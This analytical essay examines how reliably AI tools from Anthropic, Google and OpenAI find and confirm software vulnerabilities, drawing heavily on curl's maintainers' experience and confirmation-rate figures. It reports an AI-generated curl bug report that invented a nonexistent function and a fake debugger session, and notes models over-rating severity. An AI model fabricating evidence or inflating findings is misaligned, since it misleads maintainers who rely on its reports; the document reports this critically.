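The models judge severity much less reliably than they judge whether a bug exists, and reproducing a bug does not always settle how severe it is. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

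By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings, of which maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629 (12%). In May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 (6%), according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding details.

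Reports may appear unpatched for more innocent reasons. Anthropic says that many reports were recent, that it probably misses some patches, and that several maintainers were so overloaded that some asked it to slow down. A missing patch is therefore only weak evidence that maintainers rejected a report, though a patch is good evidence that they accepted it.

Garrity also questioned the claimed accuracy because Anthropic's public ledger of findings listed more withdrawn entries (245) than fixed ones (202). This comparison is probably too harsh, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn if it duplicates a known issue or if an edit replaced it. But some published counts were too high, and Anthropic lowered three of them in November, mainly because many reported findings were the same bugs as others on its list.

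### Google and OpenAI

Google's Big Sleep is an agent that searches for unknown vulnerabilities. Its first find in real software was a memory error in the SQLite database, which the developers fixed on the day they received the report (Google Project Zero, 2024). It later found another SQLite flaw, described in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. By August 2025 it had found 20 vulnerabilities in open-source software. According to Çelebi (2025), in *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection*, the agent finds and reproduces each fault, and a person verifies it before Google reports it.

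CodeMender, Google's repair agent, uses a second model as well as execution. The second model judges whether a patched function still behaves as before, and people reviewed every patch before submission (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to Help Net Security's *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches* (2026), the 2026 version first builds a proof of concept and runs it in a customer-controlled sandbox. Poireault's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (2026) reports that open-source projects had accepted 72 of its fixes during the research phase. Like Big Sleep's 20 vulnerabilities, this is a count of successes without the number of attempts.

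A tool at Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, relies more on models checking one another. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how several agents debate each suspected flaw and another agent sorts the results into confirmed, disproven and rejected. Consultants then try to reproduce the confirmed flaws and discard any they can't. In ten months the tool produced tens of thousands of findings, and 12 of the flaws had received entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. The published figures don't include how many confirmed findings the consultants failed to reproduce, which would be the most useful number for assessing correlated errors.

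OpenAI's Codex Security began as Aardvark, which tried to trigger every suspected vulnerability in a sandbox, according to *Introducing Aardvark*. Codex Security does this "where possible". OpenAI reports in *Codex Security* that the tool scanned 1.2 million commits in 30 days and raised 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. It also reports that false alarms fell by more than half during testing and that vulnerabilities the tool found had led to 14 CVE entries. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 11,353 findings the code's owners confirmed or fixed.

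Codex Security logs the suspected faults that it could not reproduce in its sandbox, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), so developers can look through them for real faults that the test missed. Nobody has published how often developers find any.

### What curl's maintainers received

The developers of curl have written in more detail than most about receiving AI-generated bug reports. In May 2025 they got a report of a serious flaw in curl's support for HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic. It included a proof of concept, setup instructions and debugger output. According to LWN, Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, checked the report and found that the function it named did not exist and the debugger session was fake. A model can invent a description of a reproduction as easily as the rest of a report, so a reproduction is evidence only when the maintainer can run it.

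Junk reports became so common that curl closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026. The reports then improved abruptly. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by April, 15% to 16% of them were confirmed as vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as before the flood of AI reports, even though reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Stenberg's *ignore the slop* adds that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring, although AI now plays some part in every report.

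Working reproducers are probably part of the reason. Producing one used to be difficult for reporters, and Stenberg says it now takes "a prompt or two". But the models improved over the same period, and the end of the bounty removed a reason to submit junk, so the change can't be credited to reproducers alone.

Some of the AI reports that curl's maintainers valued most came from ZeroPath, an AI-based analyzer that reads source code and doesn't need to build or run it. The first accurate AI report they received came from Big Sleep in August 2025. A month later, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent them a list of over 200 suspected problems, found mostly with ZeroPath, and they merged about 50 fixes from it.

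The curl project already used several static analyzers and had been fuzzed for years. But those tools need a working build, and curl has so many optional parts that no practical set of builds covers them all. A model that only read the code could search the parts those builds left out.

Rogers had also reported a flaw that shows how a strict demand for reproduction can exclude useful reports. It was in curl's support for Kerberos, a login system, over FTP. The report was correct, but no test could have triggered the flaw because another bug had already broken the feature. The maintainers still found the report useful and removed the feature entirely because of it.

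In May 2026 curl received an audit by Mythos Preview that relied almost entirely on model review. According to the audit's notes, models read the files and then verified each finding by rereading the source, without static analyzers. The audit listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* notes that many in the industry took the short list as a sign of curl's robust security rather than the model's limits.

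Running the code would probably not have removed those three false alarms, because a test would have shown curl behaving just as the audit described. The audit was wrong to count that behavior as a flaw, as the documentation would have shown.

The same problem appeared in November, when Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the maintainers' initial verdicts: 5 were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, 3 were not bugs, and 1 came with a suggested patch that would have introduced the weakness it was meant to fix.

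In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the scanner to find a use-after-free bug in curl's HTTP/2 uploads, and supplied a complete environment for reproducing it. The maintainers confirmed the bug within hours and brought the next release forward. It was the first curl flaw they had rated high severity since 2023.

Even accurate reports take time to assess, and the problems they describe take time to fix. The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July, and since 26 October they have asked people to file low- and medium-severity reports directly in the public issue tracker, where others can help. Stenberg says the project may reconsider its place in Anthropic's programme if the findings remain so minor.

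### Confirmation rates with and without reproduction

None of these organisations has published the comparison that would settle the matter, with one auditor reporting on the same code both with and without reproduction. The closest figures come from separate batches of reports:

| Reports | Evidence | Number | Real bugs of any kind | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Firefox, February 2026 | Crashing test cases | 112 | over 100 | 22 (20%) |
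| OSS Scanner to curl, November 2026 | Reproducers | 45 | 41 (91%) | 5 (11%) |
| Mythos Preview to curl, May 2026 | Reading only | 5 | 2 (40%) | 1 (20%) |
| First ZeroPath list to curl, September 2025 | Mostly reading | over 200 | about 50 fixed | not given |

For comparison, about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received earlier in 2026 described ordinary bugs, and another 15% to 16% described actual vulnerabilities. Together, these figures suggest that a little under 60% of typical reports identified a real problem.

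Reports with a working test were therefore more often about real bugs, but they were no more likely to describe vulnerabilities. The first finding is less certain than it looks in the table. Five reports is a tiny sample, and the May audit also listed about twenty ordinary bugs with barely any false alarms. Counting those, a strong model that only read the code was nearly as accurate as the scanner. ZeroPath's list dates from a year earlier, and the maintainers left some of its issues unfixed because they were too minor. By November the maintainers had also adopted a stricter standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the scanner's 11%.

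Google has given a much lower figure for crudely built AI scans, saying that often fewer than 7% of their findings are real. ITmedia's *トークン消費85％減 Googleが脆弱性を自動修正するオープンソースハーネス「Mantis」公開* (2026) reports that Google said this when announcing Mantis, an open-source harness that reproduces suspected vulnerabilities in a sandbox. But crude scans may lack more than a sandbox, and there is no comparable figure for Mantis.

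Anthropic may have the data for a better comparison. It sent maintainers 1,862 findings that outside firms had reproduced and 3,225 that the firms had not checked, but the published totals for acknowledged and patched bugs don't separate the two groups. Comparing the groups would also measure the value of an outside check more than the value of reproduction, because a report the firms haven't checked can still include a working test, as the scanner's reports to curl did.

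### Faults that nobody counted

A company can announce the vulnerabilities its auditor finds once maintainers have fixed them, but those the auditor misses become known only if someone else finds them later. curl offers an unusual chance to look for such misses. The May audit found one vulnerability and reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities. Stenberg expected curl to have published about 30 vulnerabilities for the year by the end of June, and by November the project had confirmed 81. Some of the roughly 50 later ones may be in code written after the audit, but it seems likely that many were already there in May. If the HTTP/2 flaw, a memory error, was among them, the audit missed the worst one.

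The most striking successes are long-hidden bugs. Mozilla's agents found a 20-year-old bug in Firefox's code for transforming XML, and another in table layout that fuzzers had missed for years even though a very small test case triggers it. These finds show that a model can catch bugs that people and fuzzers miss. They aren't evidence that running code exposes faults in code that a model has judged sound, because most of these audits ran code only to confirm suspected bugs.

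Relying on crashes probably also affects which faults are found. About two thirds of the CVE entries on Anthropic's list are out-of-bounds accesses or uses of freed memory, which a sanitizer can detect when the code runs. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented only 14 of the 81 curl vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026. The two samples differ in other ways, and years of fuzzing have presumably removed many of curl's memory errors.

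Some logic faults are easy to test too, because the correct behaviour is obvious. Anthropic's list includes a flaw in the cryptography library wolfSSL that let an attacker forge certificates, which a program should never accept. For less obvious cases, Stenberg has seen AI tools detect code that contradicts its comments or a protocol's specification. Comments and specifications give these tools a reference for correct behaviour that most conventional tools lack, although outdated comments can cause false positives.

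The records contain even less about blind spots shared by models that write code and models that audit it. People wrote most of the audited code, much of it before language models could program. The 1.2 million commits that Codex Security scanned in early 2026 probably included a fair amount of model-written code, but OpenAI doesn't report which findings were in that code. A useful record would state, for each fault, whether a person or a model wrote the faulty lines, which auditors had missed it, and what kind of check exposed it.
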